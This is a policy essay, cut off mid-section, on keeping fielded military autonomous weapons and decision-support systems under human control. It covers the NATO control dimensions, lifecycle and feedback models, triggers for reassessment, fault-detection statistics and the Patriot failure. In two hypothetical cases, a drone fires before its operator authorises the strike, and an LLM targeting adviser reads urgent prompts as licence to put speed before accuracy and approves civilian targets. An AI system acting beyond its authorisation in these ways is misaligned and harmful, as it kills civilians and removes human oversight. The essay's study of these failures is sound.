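# Reassessing and redesigning fielded military autonomous systems to keep them under human control

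## Human control of a military autonomous system

A military autonomous system is a machine or software that carries out part of a military task, such as searching for targets, without a person directing each step. Human control of such a system is people's ability to make informed choices in time to produce the effects they want and prevent those they do not. Ministries contribute to this control by setting policy, engineers by dividing the work between operator and machine, testers by judging the product, and commanders by deciding where and when to use it. Much of this work happens before the system reaches an operational unit. The system may then stay in service for decades, and the early decisions may no longer fit as policy, the enemy and the system's software change.

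Governments have debated human control mainly in relation to weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference in November then gave states two more years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. So for now, national policy and engineering practice have to supply most of the detail about what control requires.

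### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and the expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses a similar one. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen, gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which defend ships against incoming threats at close range. Engineers developed both in the 1970s without any AI. An operator switches the system on and sets limits on, for instance, the speed and angle of approach. The system then fires on any target within those limits, including friendly ones. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy are also autonomous weapon systems. They fly a search pattern over a general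 area and dive into a target of a preset class, such as enemy radars.

Some scholars use a much stricter definition, calling a system autonomous only if it can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Schraagen replies that no current weapon would meet this definition, and that commanders would very likely refuse one that did because they could not predict its behavior. The broader definition is more useful for anyone concerned with weapons already in service.

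Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator can override it, and under the expert group's text, it is autonomous even if a human set the parameters of its targets. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the weapon works after activation, not how much control people have over it.

A decision-support system is software that advises people on the use of force, for example by proposing targets, but does not engage them. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the think tank cep, cites investigative reporting that Israel's Habsora system recommended bombing sites in Gaza at a volume no human analysts could match. A person using such software still decides whether to strike, but a high volume of proposals can leave very little time to consider each one, so the presence of a human decision does not prove human control.

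A hypothetical surveillance-and-strike drone shows how similar a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can be. The drone patrols an assigned area with a camera, and its software compares the vehicles in view with a target profile that planners loaded before the flight. In its ordinary mode, the software provides decision support by sending each match to an operator, who approves or refuses a strike. Commanders can also authorise a second mode before launch, in which the drone acts as an autonomous weapon and attacks matching vehicles by itself within a set area and period. When the system is first delivered, each operator watches one drone over a reliable video link and has about a minute to judge each match.

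### Live supervision and prior control

Most discussion of human control concerns live control, which people exercise while the system is running. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives several reasons why live control may not be feasible. Jamming or bad conditions can cut communications. Some defensive weapons must respond faster than a person can. One operator may have to follow more systems, or take in more information, than anyone could. The paper adds that live supervision is sometimes undesirable even where it is possible.

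Operators may also be unable to step in when needed, so a live link and an abort button may give less protection than they seem to. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that a system may watch for a long time before anything happens, and that operators will struggle to stay vigilant while they wait. Schraagen, drawing on older research into automation, writes that people who have been out of the loop for long lose the skill to take over, and that the better the automation, the less likely they are to manage it when they must.

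When live supervision fails, people can rely only on prior control, meaning the limits on place, time, targets or behaviour that they set before the mission. The expert group's draft mentions limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A commander who restricts the drone's autonomous mode to an empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes has exercised considerable control, though nobody will be watching when it fires. But prior control requires people to foresee what they would otherwise have seen. Boardman and McNeish say that planners have to account in advance for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that may arise. If displaced families start driving through the drone's area an hour after launch and the link is down, only the limits set that morning can protect them.

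States differ on how far prior control can replace live control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group asked delegations whether they accepted that people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Türkiye answered, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Military researchers have also accepted that control need not be constant and direct. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published in December 2025, treats real-time and prior control as two forms of human control, and also distinguishes control by one person from control shared among several.

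### The six dimensions of control

HFM-330, a research group on human control of AI-based systems, wrote that NATO report. Boardman and McNeish give the group's working description, which is that humans have control when they can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system, either to enable a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. The description deliberately leaves room for two kinds of control that earlier NATO work had separated, "meaningful" control, which serves legal and ethical duties, and "effective" control, which serves performance.

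Behind it lie six dimensions from an earlier NATO exploratory team. Each is a matter of degree, and each can change during use.

*Freedom of choice* is the degree to which the user can choose among all the possible courses of action. The drone's operator has more of it if they can refuse, ask for another pass or refer the case to a commander. Orders affect this freedom as much as the interface does. If a headquarters instructs operators to approve every match above a certain confidence score, they are no longer free to refuse those matches, even though the refusal button is still on the screen.

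*Ability to influence the system* is how far the user can change its behaviour, either in real time or through limits set beforehand. The drone's user can send an abort command over the link, and planners load limits before take-off. If the link is jammed, the abort command can't reach the drone, but the limits still apply.

The operator needs enough *time* to take in the information, decide, and act before it is too late. A minute may be enough to compare a truck with the target profile, but it is probably not enough to call a neighbouring unit and ask whose truck it is.

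*Understanding of the situation* must be accurate enough for an informed choice. The drone's camera may show the truck clearly but not show that it has been carrying patients since the morning. This requirement is harder to meet under prior control, because planners need to understand a situation that has not yet arisen.

*Understanding of the system* covers its current state, the source and quality of its information, and the reasons for its recommendations. If the drone's software marks the truck as hostile, the operator needs to know whether that is based on the present image or on one from ten minutes ago. The way information is presented also affects understanding. Trabucco suggests that operators may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not, although the figures are equivalent.

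*Ability to predict behaviour* is how well the user can tell how the system will act in different circumstances. Operators of the drone should know what it does at dusk, in rain, or when the link drops halfway through an approach. This dimension has been disputed in Geneva. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of a passage that required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. By July the draft report again contained requirements on all four points, which the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed.

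The dimensions depend on one another. Detailed knowledge of the drone's software helps an operator little if there are only four seconds to apply it. Even with an hour to decide, an operator who cannot tell what the picture shows is not much better off.

### Nominal control

Control is nominal when a person is present but lacks the time, understanding or means to influence the outcome in an informed way. Boardman and McNeish describe this as an illusion of control. They connect it with the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the position of a person who takes the blame for a machine's behaviour, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

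Trabucco describes a fictional case in which an AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. Although a person was at the controls and received a request for permission, the operator had little time to reach a judgement, and the lack of a reply did not stop the drone from firing.

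She argues that asking whether this operator had meaningful control is the wrong question because it ignores the developers who set the system's boundaries and the planner who authorised its use there. That seems right, but wider responsibility does not make the operator's role any more real. A design that relies on the operator to prevent a bad strike has to give the operator the means to do so. If it does not, it would be more honest to treat the drone as autonomous and rely on limits set in advance.

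It is hard to tell from an organisation chart or a procedure manual whether human control is real or only nominal, since the "human approval" step looks the same in both cases. Evaluators have to observe what happens when an operator tries to withhold approval.

### Is the term too vague to test?

Real human control has usually been called "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 used the phrase in a report. It named three elements: adequate information for those planning and carrying out an attack, a positive action by a human operator to start it, and accountability for the outcome. Trabucco criticises all three. She argues that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, that requiring a positive action for every attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes afterwards and does not change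 how the weapon behaves. She considers the lack of an agreed threshold at which control becomes meaningful a more serious problem. US policy avoids the phrase and refers to appropriate human judgment. The Geneva group settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more precise.

Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) argues that the term "meaningful human control" is common in the debate, but its lack of clarity limits its use in making policy or law. The objection has some force, because a testing officer cannot pass or fail a drone on whether human control of it is "meaningful" without a clearer definition.

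HFM-330 responded by turning the dimensions into system requirements, which are statements precise enough to test or measure. The group drafted examples with blanks for quantities such as "sufficient time", and each project fills in its own criteria and acceptance tests. For the drone, evaluators could measure how long trained operators need to check a proposal and catch a wrong one. The design could fail if they need longer than the minute the system allows.

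This answers much of the objection. It replaces one untestable question with several that can be tested, and it shows where a dispute lies. Two states may agree, for example, that an operator needs time but disagree about how much. Setting the threshold is still a matter of judgement, because measurement cannot determine how many wrong approvals in a hundred are tolerable. Boardman and McNeish also give no rule for trading one dimension against another, and they say that specific methods need significant further work. Passing on all six dimensions would be good evidence of control under the test conditions, but weaker evidence of control under others.

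### Showing control at delivery and losing it later

Armed forces use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check whether a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. Boardman and McNeish want TEVV to formally assess the human role as well, across the system's full range of intended uses and together with the other systems around it.

Legal review is a separate check, in which a state assesses whether it can lawfully use a new or changed weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to conduct this review. A system could pass legal review and still fail the check on human control because the law of armed conflict, as Trabucco reads it, does not explicitly require human control.

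Both produce a finding about a particular system, used by particular people in a particular setting. The dimensions of control are relations between these things, so a change in any of them can invalidate the finding even if the drone does not change. Suppose the drone passes every test and goes to its first unit. Two years later, the enemy has learned to jam the video link, and the unit increasingly uses the autonomous mode, which its commanders had meant for open desert. Staff shortages leave each operator with four drones, and less than a minute for each proposal when two arrive together. A software update improves recognition on average but changes the kinds of mistake the system makes, and experienced operators keep looking for the old ones.

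Each change had a sensible reason, and someone quite possibly signed off on it. None of them was a decision to give up control, and each may have looked too minor to reopen the original approval. Boardman and McNeish warn that control can also be lost across several connected systems while each one still appears to be under control. They conclude that forces will have to reassess human control rapidly, in theatre and during operations, and they count this among the problems that still need work.

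## Lifecycle models and how they return to earlier stages

A lifecycle model divides the work on a system into stages, from the first policy decision to the review after a mission, and assigns tasks to each. Engineers have long used such models to plan development. Boardman and McNeish stress that the stages form a continuous cycle. This matters most for a fielded system, which has already been through every stage once. If human control of it has weakened, someone has to return it to an earlier stage. A useful model should therefore specify what triggers a return, which stage the system goes back to, who decides, and how fast.

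### The six stages of the NATO lifecycle

The NATO research group HFM-330 based its lifecycle on the practice of its member nations. The first stage covers law, policy, doctrine, organisational culture and the operating environment. Here politicians, policymakers and military leaders decide, among other things, how much human control a force will require. For the surveillance-and-strike drone, a ministry permits or forbids the autonomous mode at this stage. Leaders routinely revise such decisions, so Boardman and McNeish want regular reviews of how each revision affects human control.

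In their view, design and development has the most apparent and potentially the greatest effect on the human role. Engineers study what users need, write the requirements and divide the work between person and machine. The drone's designers settled on one minute per match at this stage. Project managers should treat the loss of human involvement as a separate risk and update their assessment of it as usability test results come in.

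At the third stage, TEVV, evaluators decide whether that division of work suits the intended uses. For example, if they test only one drone per operator, they have not shown that an operator can manage four.

The next stage, training, rehearsal and mission planning, prepares the force for a particular threat, terrain and legal situation. Operators and commanders learn what the system can and cannot do in each of its modes, and planners set the constraints. Most prior control over the drone comes from this stage. During mission execution, commanders and operators make the tactical decisions within standing procedures. They can intervene, tighten the limits or change how much the machine does by itself. For example, a commander can increase human control without changing the design by forbidding the autonomous mode for an afternoon.

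In the last stage, debrief, reviewers consider whether the system behaved as intended and whether people used it as intended. Boardman and McNeish think this feedback is especially important just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain a model, and when a unit takes the system into a new environment. They also want channels for reporting poor performance, misuse, ethical concerns and loss of control.

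### What the NATO model provides for going back

Boardman and McNeish devote only a few lines of their paper to returning to earlier stages. They write that the lifecycle is "highly likely to be iterative in nature". Forces may need to reassess a system when policy changes, or when the context of use or the operating environment changes radically. They may then have to carry out design and TEVV quickly in the field, in response to operational requirements and user feedback. Elsewhere, Boardman and McNeish also call for reassessment when a force connects a system to others.

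The paper specifies what sends a system back and which stages it returns to. However, "rapidly" could mean hours or months, and the paper does not identify who decides that a change is radical enough. Returning the system to design and TEVV is sensible but difficult in practice, because in peacetime a manufacturer and a test organisation usually do this work, far from the unit that has the problem. Doing it in the field means either bringing those people forward or giving some of their authority to people already there.

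### The sunrise diagram

An older model came out of the Geneva talks in 2018, when Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the UN expert group, showed delegations a slide of the points at which people can exert control over a weapon. It covered research and development, testing, deployment, and use. Some delegations wanted to add national policy at the beginning and an assessment of use at the end. The group's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) therefore lists six "touch points", from political direction before development to post-use assessment. Britain later submitted a version of this "sunrise" diagram that added a layer of example activities and a layer of wider influences, such as regulation and standards.

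The diagram is mainly meant to show how many people contribute to control, and it does little to connect the last touch point with the earlier ones. Delegations discussed the period after use mainly in terms of accountability, which might require a weapon's actions to be recordable, auditable or explainable. An accountability inquiry could well find that an operator had too little time, but the group did not say that such a finding should lead to a review of the design.

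The group's conclusions contain one rule for reopening earlier work. If a modification significantly changes the use of an existing weapon, states must review it to make sure that it complies with international humanitarian law. Delegations still had questions about this rule, such as whether a self-learning system would need a new review every time it changed itself.

The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the British paper in its *Letter to the UK government*, but warned that Britain's description of control might place disproportionate weight on early research and development. The group wanted more attention to how people keep control of decisions on the battlefield. By contrast, Boardman and McNeish cite the ethicist Steven Umbrello, who argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may still not understand why the system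 behaves as it does.

Both points apply to fielded systems. By Umbrello's point, a unit sometimes has to return to the design stage because an operator cannot make up for a bad division of work by trying harder. But a design decision controls today's mission only if its assumptions are still true, so someone has to check them in the field.

### A grid of three layers and three periods

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum arranged the means of control in a grid. Its rows are governance, the socio-technical layer (people working with technology) and the technical layer, and its columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish call it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature and fill its nine cells with examples, such as legal advice to commanders (governance, during deployment) and the analysis of critical incidents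 (socio-technical layer, after deployment).

Their examples for the technical layer during deployment include rapid TEVV for systems that engineers have refined, retrained or adapted. Retesting a redesigned system thus becomes a normal part of deployment and does not have to wait until the system returns from the field.

However, a grid sorts activities without connecting them. If an analyst finds after deployment that operators misread the display, the grid has no step for passing that finding to the designers. Verdiesen's doctoral dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), adds a feedback loop in which people use lessons from the review after one deployment when setting the values, norms or technical requirements before the next.

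How soon lessons reach the next planner depends on what counts as a deployment. It could take only hours if a deployment is a single flight, but if it is a six-month tour, the unit may repeat the same mistake for half a year. The grid allows either reading, since a user can apply it to a system's whole life or to one operation.

Verdiesen prefers the term "human oversight" to "meaningful human control". She argues that in engineering and in the military, control implies the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and that nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon is on its way. Some autonomous weapons have an abort command, so the second claim doesn't hold for all of them, but it does hold for the drone whenever the enemy jams its link. The review after the flight is then the first chance anyone has to correct the drone's behaviour.

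### Two engineering models

Engineers have given more attention to who is responsible for each task. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle*, a white paper that the IEEE Standards Association published in October 2024, covers the technical considerations that a force needs in order to meet legal requirements and determine human responsibility. The framework has nine stages and five activities that recur at every stage.

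Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They keep three of the recurring activities, so at each stage someone evaluates the legal, regulatory and policy requirements, considers the people involved, including their training, and assesses the risks. A force that follows the model will therefore look at the law and the human role again after fielding the system.

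Assaad and Hepworth use the example of software that helps a commander direct several uncrewed vehicles. They treat the commander as part of the system that evaluators must test. They also want each vehicle tested both alone and with the others, because a vehicle that works alone can fail in combination. Once the software is in service, its maintenance is hard to forecast. Updates may affect its data, functions or interfaces. The model may also need to be recertified to catch "data drift", in which the data it processes in use diverge from its training data.

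Their answer to who decides is clearer than HFM-330's. A force must assign one or more people to each recurring activity and document who they are. But this requirement doesn't establish who can order a redesign, since the person responsible for a system's risk assessment may have no power to ground it.

Assaad and Hepworth's lifecycle is weaker at returning to earlier stages. All the upgrade work belongs to the deployment stage, so a team could replace the drone's recognition model and certify the new one without asking whether the operator's job still makes sense. Considering the people is one of the lifecycle's recurring activities, but in the deployment stage it consists of checking qualifications and providing education and training. The team would probably give an overloaded operator more training instead of redesigning the job.

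### TNO's feedback loops

TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, has developed a model centred on returning to earlier stages. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) describes its four nested loops. The governance loop sets principles and rules, and the design loop specifies what people and AI will each do. The development loop covers building the system, preparing the organisation around it and validating the result. The operation loop, the innermost, covers preparing and carrying out missions. Each outer loop sets conditions for the loops inside it, and experience from the inner loops can lead to changes in the outer ones.

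Reviews before, during or after an operation can start a new round of development, design or even governance. Reasons for a new round include new laws, changed values, new circumstances and incidents in use. A decision not to deploy the AI can also be a reason, since Heijnen and colleagues want people to examine what that decision implies about the design.

Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) described an earlier version in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*. Their version adds that a force may need to repeat one or more loops at the start of each new mission, and that it should check the system periodically even if nothing has gone wrong. These checks can catch slow changes that nobody would think worth reporting.

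In that version, a team of stakeholders has a mandate to make the decisions. It might include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations. Some formal body, probably the government, chooses who takes part. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. In the later version, responsibilities depend on the methods a project chooses, and Heijnen and colleagues concede that participants may lack the time or money to take part. A stakeholder team might do well at deciding whether a ministry should keep an autonomous mode, but it seems unlikely to be able to meet between two sorties.

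The TNO researchers are the only ones in this group to give figures for how quickly methods of control take effect. They sort the methods by the time between a person's action and its effect on the behaviour of the system as a whole. "Immediate" means under ten seconds, "medium" up to a day, and "long" more than a day. All the methods they list in the governance, design and development loops are long. The immediate and medium methods, such as taking over a machine remotely or planning a mission with it, all belong to operation. These figures set no deadline for a redesign, but they suggest that a unit with a problem today will have to rely on options that designers have already provided.

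In a scenario from Elands and colleagues, small armed drones are heading for a UN compound while refugees approach it on foot. The commander has avoided firing at drones above the refugees, because wreckage and grenades could fall on the people below, but then she loses her camera feed. She can keep firing, stop, or switch the defensive system to fully automatic. She switches to automatic, although it is less accurate. She can do this within moments only because the designers had already built in a rule against attacking drones above people.

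Between development and operation, people configure the system for a particular deployment. Heijnen and colleagues write that discussion often neglects this step and that methods to support it are lacking. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to change a system in the field, because configuration is the closest a unit can come to redesigning the system by itself. They also warn against developers making design choices while writing code, such as how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour. Engineers working on urgent fixes will be under pressure to make such choices as they code.

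### The models compared

"Blank" in the table marks a question that a model leaves open.

| Model | What sends a system back | To which stage | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFM-330 lifecycle, as described by Boardman and McNeish | New policy, radical change of context, feedback from use | Design and TEVV | Blank | "Rapidly", with no time limit |
| Sunrise diagram, UN Group of Governmental Experts | A modification that significantly changes a weapon's use | Legal review | Blank | Blank |
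| Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum's grid, with examples from Boardman and McNeish | Refining, retraining or adapting the system | TEVV during deployment | Blank | "Rapid", with no time limit |
| Assaad and Hepworth, adapted from IEEE | Maintenance needs, including data drift | Blank; upgrades stay within deployment | A documented person for each activity, with no stated power to order a redesign | Blank |
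| TNO feedback loops, Heijnen and colleagues | New law, values or context; incidents; in the 2023 version, a periodic check | Any of the four loops | Stakeholders chosen for each system | Time classes for methods, but no limit for a return |

### Sending the drone back from debrief to design

Two years into the drone's service, an operator responsible for watching four aircraft mentions at a debrief that two target proposals arrived together and that she approved the second without really looking at it. The vehicle was a lawful target, so there is no incident to investigate.

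The operator's report would count as a loss of human control in HFM-330's debrief stage. It is less certain that the report would send the drone back to an earlier stage, because the context has changed a great deal but no single change was radical. However, the report is feedback from use, which is probably enough to justify a redesign. The UN group's rule would not help, because no modification to the drone caused this situation. In the grid's example, rapid TEVV follows changes to the system, so it would cover the drone's last software update but could easily miss the change in staffing. The team might have found the problem through TNO's periodic check before the operator spoke up, if someone had thought to look at workload.

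The next decision is which lifecycle stage should handle the problem. The unit could train operators to deal with two proposals at once, or its planners could go back to assigning fewer drones to each operator. Designers could change the software so that it holds the second proposal until the operator has dealt with the first, and cancels it if she runs out of time. Training is the cheapest option and the least likely to work, because it doesn't give the operator more time. HFM-330's lifecycle and TNO's loops both allow a return to design. Under Assaad and Hepworth's model, the problem would most likely stay within deployment.

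It is also unclear who would choose. The unit's commander can reduce the number of drones the same day but cannot rewrite the software. The manufacturer can, but it should not judge how many unexamined approvals are tolerable. Without a named decision-maker, each office can reasonably assume that another is responsible. A general model can fairly leave deadlines to national procedure, since a confusing icon and a fault in target selection need to be fixed at different speeds. Differences in how armed forces are organised are a weaker reason for leaving out the decision-maker. Assaad and Hepworth require a force to document who is responsible without specifying who it must be, and the other models could require the same for the decision to reopen a design.

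The unit flies again the next morning, while a lasting fix is still being prepared. None of the models in the table automatically includes an interim restriction, a limit on use during that time, in a reassessment. The commander can impose one at the planning stage, but must remember to do so.

Boardman and McNeish leave the problem of reassessing systems quickly during use for further work. They rank it, along with the complexity of many systems acting together, as potentially the most important of the challenges they leave open.

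## Recognising that a fielded system must be reassessed

A unit can send a system back to an earlier stage only if someone notices that the old approval no longer holds. The operator who approved a target without looking at it noticed the problem and reported it at the debrief. Other problems are much harder to see, and some are discovered even though neither the system nor its surroundings have changed.

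### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a change or finding that makes a reassessment due. There are four kinds: a change in the rules, in the system, in the operating context, or only in what people know about the system.

Rule changes, such as the 2026 revisions to US policy, are usually the easiest to notice because someone has to issue them. If a ministry decides that one operator may supervise at most two surveillance-and-strike drones, every unit with four drones per operator is out of compliance the same day, even though the drones themselves have not changed.

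Engineers generally know when they have changed a system by fitting a new camera or updating its software. But if a model keeps learning in service, its weights (the numbers that determine its output) may shift a little at a time, as the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2025) points out in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. It is then unclear when the model has changed enough to require new tests.

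A fielded system's operating context can change without anyone formally approving the change. The enemy may start using a new jammer without warning, and in a unit that loses an operator every few months, the others may end up controlling more drones each without anyone deciding this. US policy covers such changes. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review (the additional approval by senior defence officials) if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. But people in the field still have to notice the difference and report it.

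### When only knowledge changes

The fourth and least intuitive kind of trigger is what Kwik calls an epistemic transformation. Neither the system nor its environment changes, but people learn of a behaviour that they could not have known about before. Kwik distinguishes this from a factual transformation, which is an observable change in a system or its environment after deployment, and explains the difference with two hypothetical cases.

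In one scenario, several platoons use autonomous drones in the same region for a month. The drones kill several civilians by mistake because the software misclassifies people wearing a pattern found in local traditional clothing when the camera sees it from a particular angle. The software already had this flaw during testing, but the testers, who had taken typical regional clothing into account, did not discover that the angle mattered.

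In the other case, officers use a chat window to consult a targeting adviser, a decision-support system built on a large language model. It performed reliably in tests and earlier deployments. This time the officers are under pressure and unknowingly phrase their prompts with urgency. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and it misidentifies targets. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The system's engineers did not know it could behave this way.

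Most rules on repeating a review apply when someone modifies a weapon, and nobody had modified either of these systems. Kwik doubts that better testing beforehand could make up for this. A battlefield presents a practically endless range of inputs, and machine-learning models can fail abruptly on inputs that look harmless to people.

The second case is less clear-cut than Kwik suggests. He writes that the environment did not change, but the officers' haste, which set off the failure, was arguably new. He acknowledges that testers might have found the flaw by simulating a stressful operation, though people who know they are in a simulation may write differently. Whether such a case counts as a change of context or of knowledge depends on whether anyone had thought of the officers' mood as part of the context. A commander doesn't need to settle this, and units should be able to report unexpected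 behaviour without first identifying a change that caused it.

### How people notice

Kwik's proposal for systems in use, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, has two parts. Iterative Awareness means finding out what a system has done, particularly to civilians, and Proactive Response means acting on that knowledge before the next use. (A companion proposal, Iterative Review, keeps the legal review open to revision.)

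Debriefs can reveal near misses that no sensor would register, such as the drone operator's unexamined approval. In guidance that Kwik quotes, the US Army points out that units can prevent civilian casualties by learning from near misses. However, an operator who has approved a wrong target without realising it cannot report the mistake in a debrief.

Incident reports, when someone combines them, can reveal a pattern that the people present at a single incident would miss. In the clothing case, each platoon commander might see one misidentification and dismiss it as an anomaly, since isolated failures are common in military equipment. Kwik therefore wants units to share reports with each other and with superiors who can see the pattern. He also wants the reports to cover harm to civilians. Most assessments after an attack, he writes, focus on whether it achieved its objective and whether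 the target needs another strike. An assessor can therefore record a destroyed building as a success without checking whether civilians were inside.

A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children in February 2026. Part of the US military had known for years that the target record was out of date. The school had been fenced off from the neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016, according to the New York Times analysis summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, describes how an analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to help select targets in Iran, but its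 part in this strike is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and notes that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

Logged data can reveal causes that witnesses could not identify. Kwik suggests that design standards could require AI systems to record every input and the resulting output, much as airliners carry flight recorders. Reports from the platoons might show that the drones were misidentifying local civilians, but engineers would need technical data to trace the errors to a particular pattern and angle.

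Statistics can show that performance is gradually changing, for instance when the season changes or the enemy adapts. Suppose operators refused 5 per cent of the drone's proposals in its first year and now refuse 12 per cent. In 200 proposals, that is 24 refusals instead of about 10, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The software may have become less reliable, or the operators may have become more careful. A fall in refusals could be more worrying, because operators with four drones each may have stopped checking the proposals.

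Such comparisons also need a baseline from testing, and units may not have a good one. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, writes that some accelerated US programmes have no formal test strategy and that users often receive disconnected or incomplete information about test results.

Outside reports of civilian harm can correct a force's own assessment, because investigators on the ground may learn who died when the sensors showed only a destroyed vehicle. But these reports tend to be slow. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published an analysis of early AI-assisted US targeting in Somalia in November 2026, years after the experiments. The analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This may inform future policy, but it came too late for anyone to restrict the system during those operations.

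A force also needs staff to read such reports and follow them up. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and ended it in 2025. In July, Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that US Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, had cut its team for this work from ten people to one.

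### The arithmetic of detection

Even a diligent unit may wait a long time to see a rare fault. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of engagements, the probability that it does not occur in *n* engagements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, that probability must fall to 5 per cent, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 engagements, the unit would need 2,995 engagements.

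A unit that makes 10 engagements a day needs 300 days to reach 3,000 engagements, while ten such units that pool their reports need 30 days.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that people recognise and report the fault the first time it occurs. Commanders may well treat a single case as an accident and suspect a pattern only after a second. Many cases also go unreported. Drug side effects are under-reported too, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a check in which analysts multiply the observed cases by up to ten. The table accounts for both problems, using the same fault.

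| Event, with 95% probability | Engagements needed | One unit, 10 a day | Ten units pooling reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs at least once | About 3,000 | 300 days | 30 days |
| The fault occurs at least twice | About 4,740 | 474 days | 47 days |
| Someone reports it at least once, if units report one case in ten | About 30,000 | More than 8 years | 300 days |

Pooling reports also makes a pattern easier to recognise. In 30 days, the ten units together can expect about three faults. Any one unit has only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least two, but an office that receives every report has about an 80 per cent chance. This supports Kwik's case for horizontal reporting, since most of the commanders in his example would have had at most one incident to consider.

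The calculation assumes that every engagement carries the same risk. In the clothing case, the risk depends on the region, so adding reports from other regions would do little to reveal the fault and might make it look rarer than it is. An analyst should therefore group reports by place and conditions as well as counting them.

A record with no observed faults does not rule out a rare one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three" that drug-safety specialists use. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. So a unit that has seen no fault in a month of 300 engagements can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a fault rate above about 1 in 100, and the fault in this example is ten times rarer.

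### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

A force can also detect a fault in time but fail to act on it. In February 1991, the US Army received evidence of a serious fault in its Patriot air defence system two weeks before the fault contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reconstructed the events in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

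Engineers originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected crews to move it often to avoid detection and to run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army put Patriot batteries in largely permanent positions, and crews left them running for days. The Army also used the Patriot for the first time against Scud missiles, which Iraq was firing and which flew at about Mach 5.

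When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that area, known as the range gate. If an object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted this count for the calculation, but its 24-bit registers could not hold the converted value exactly. The error grew with the count, reaching 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

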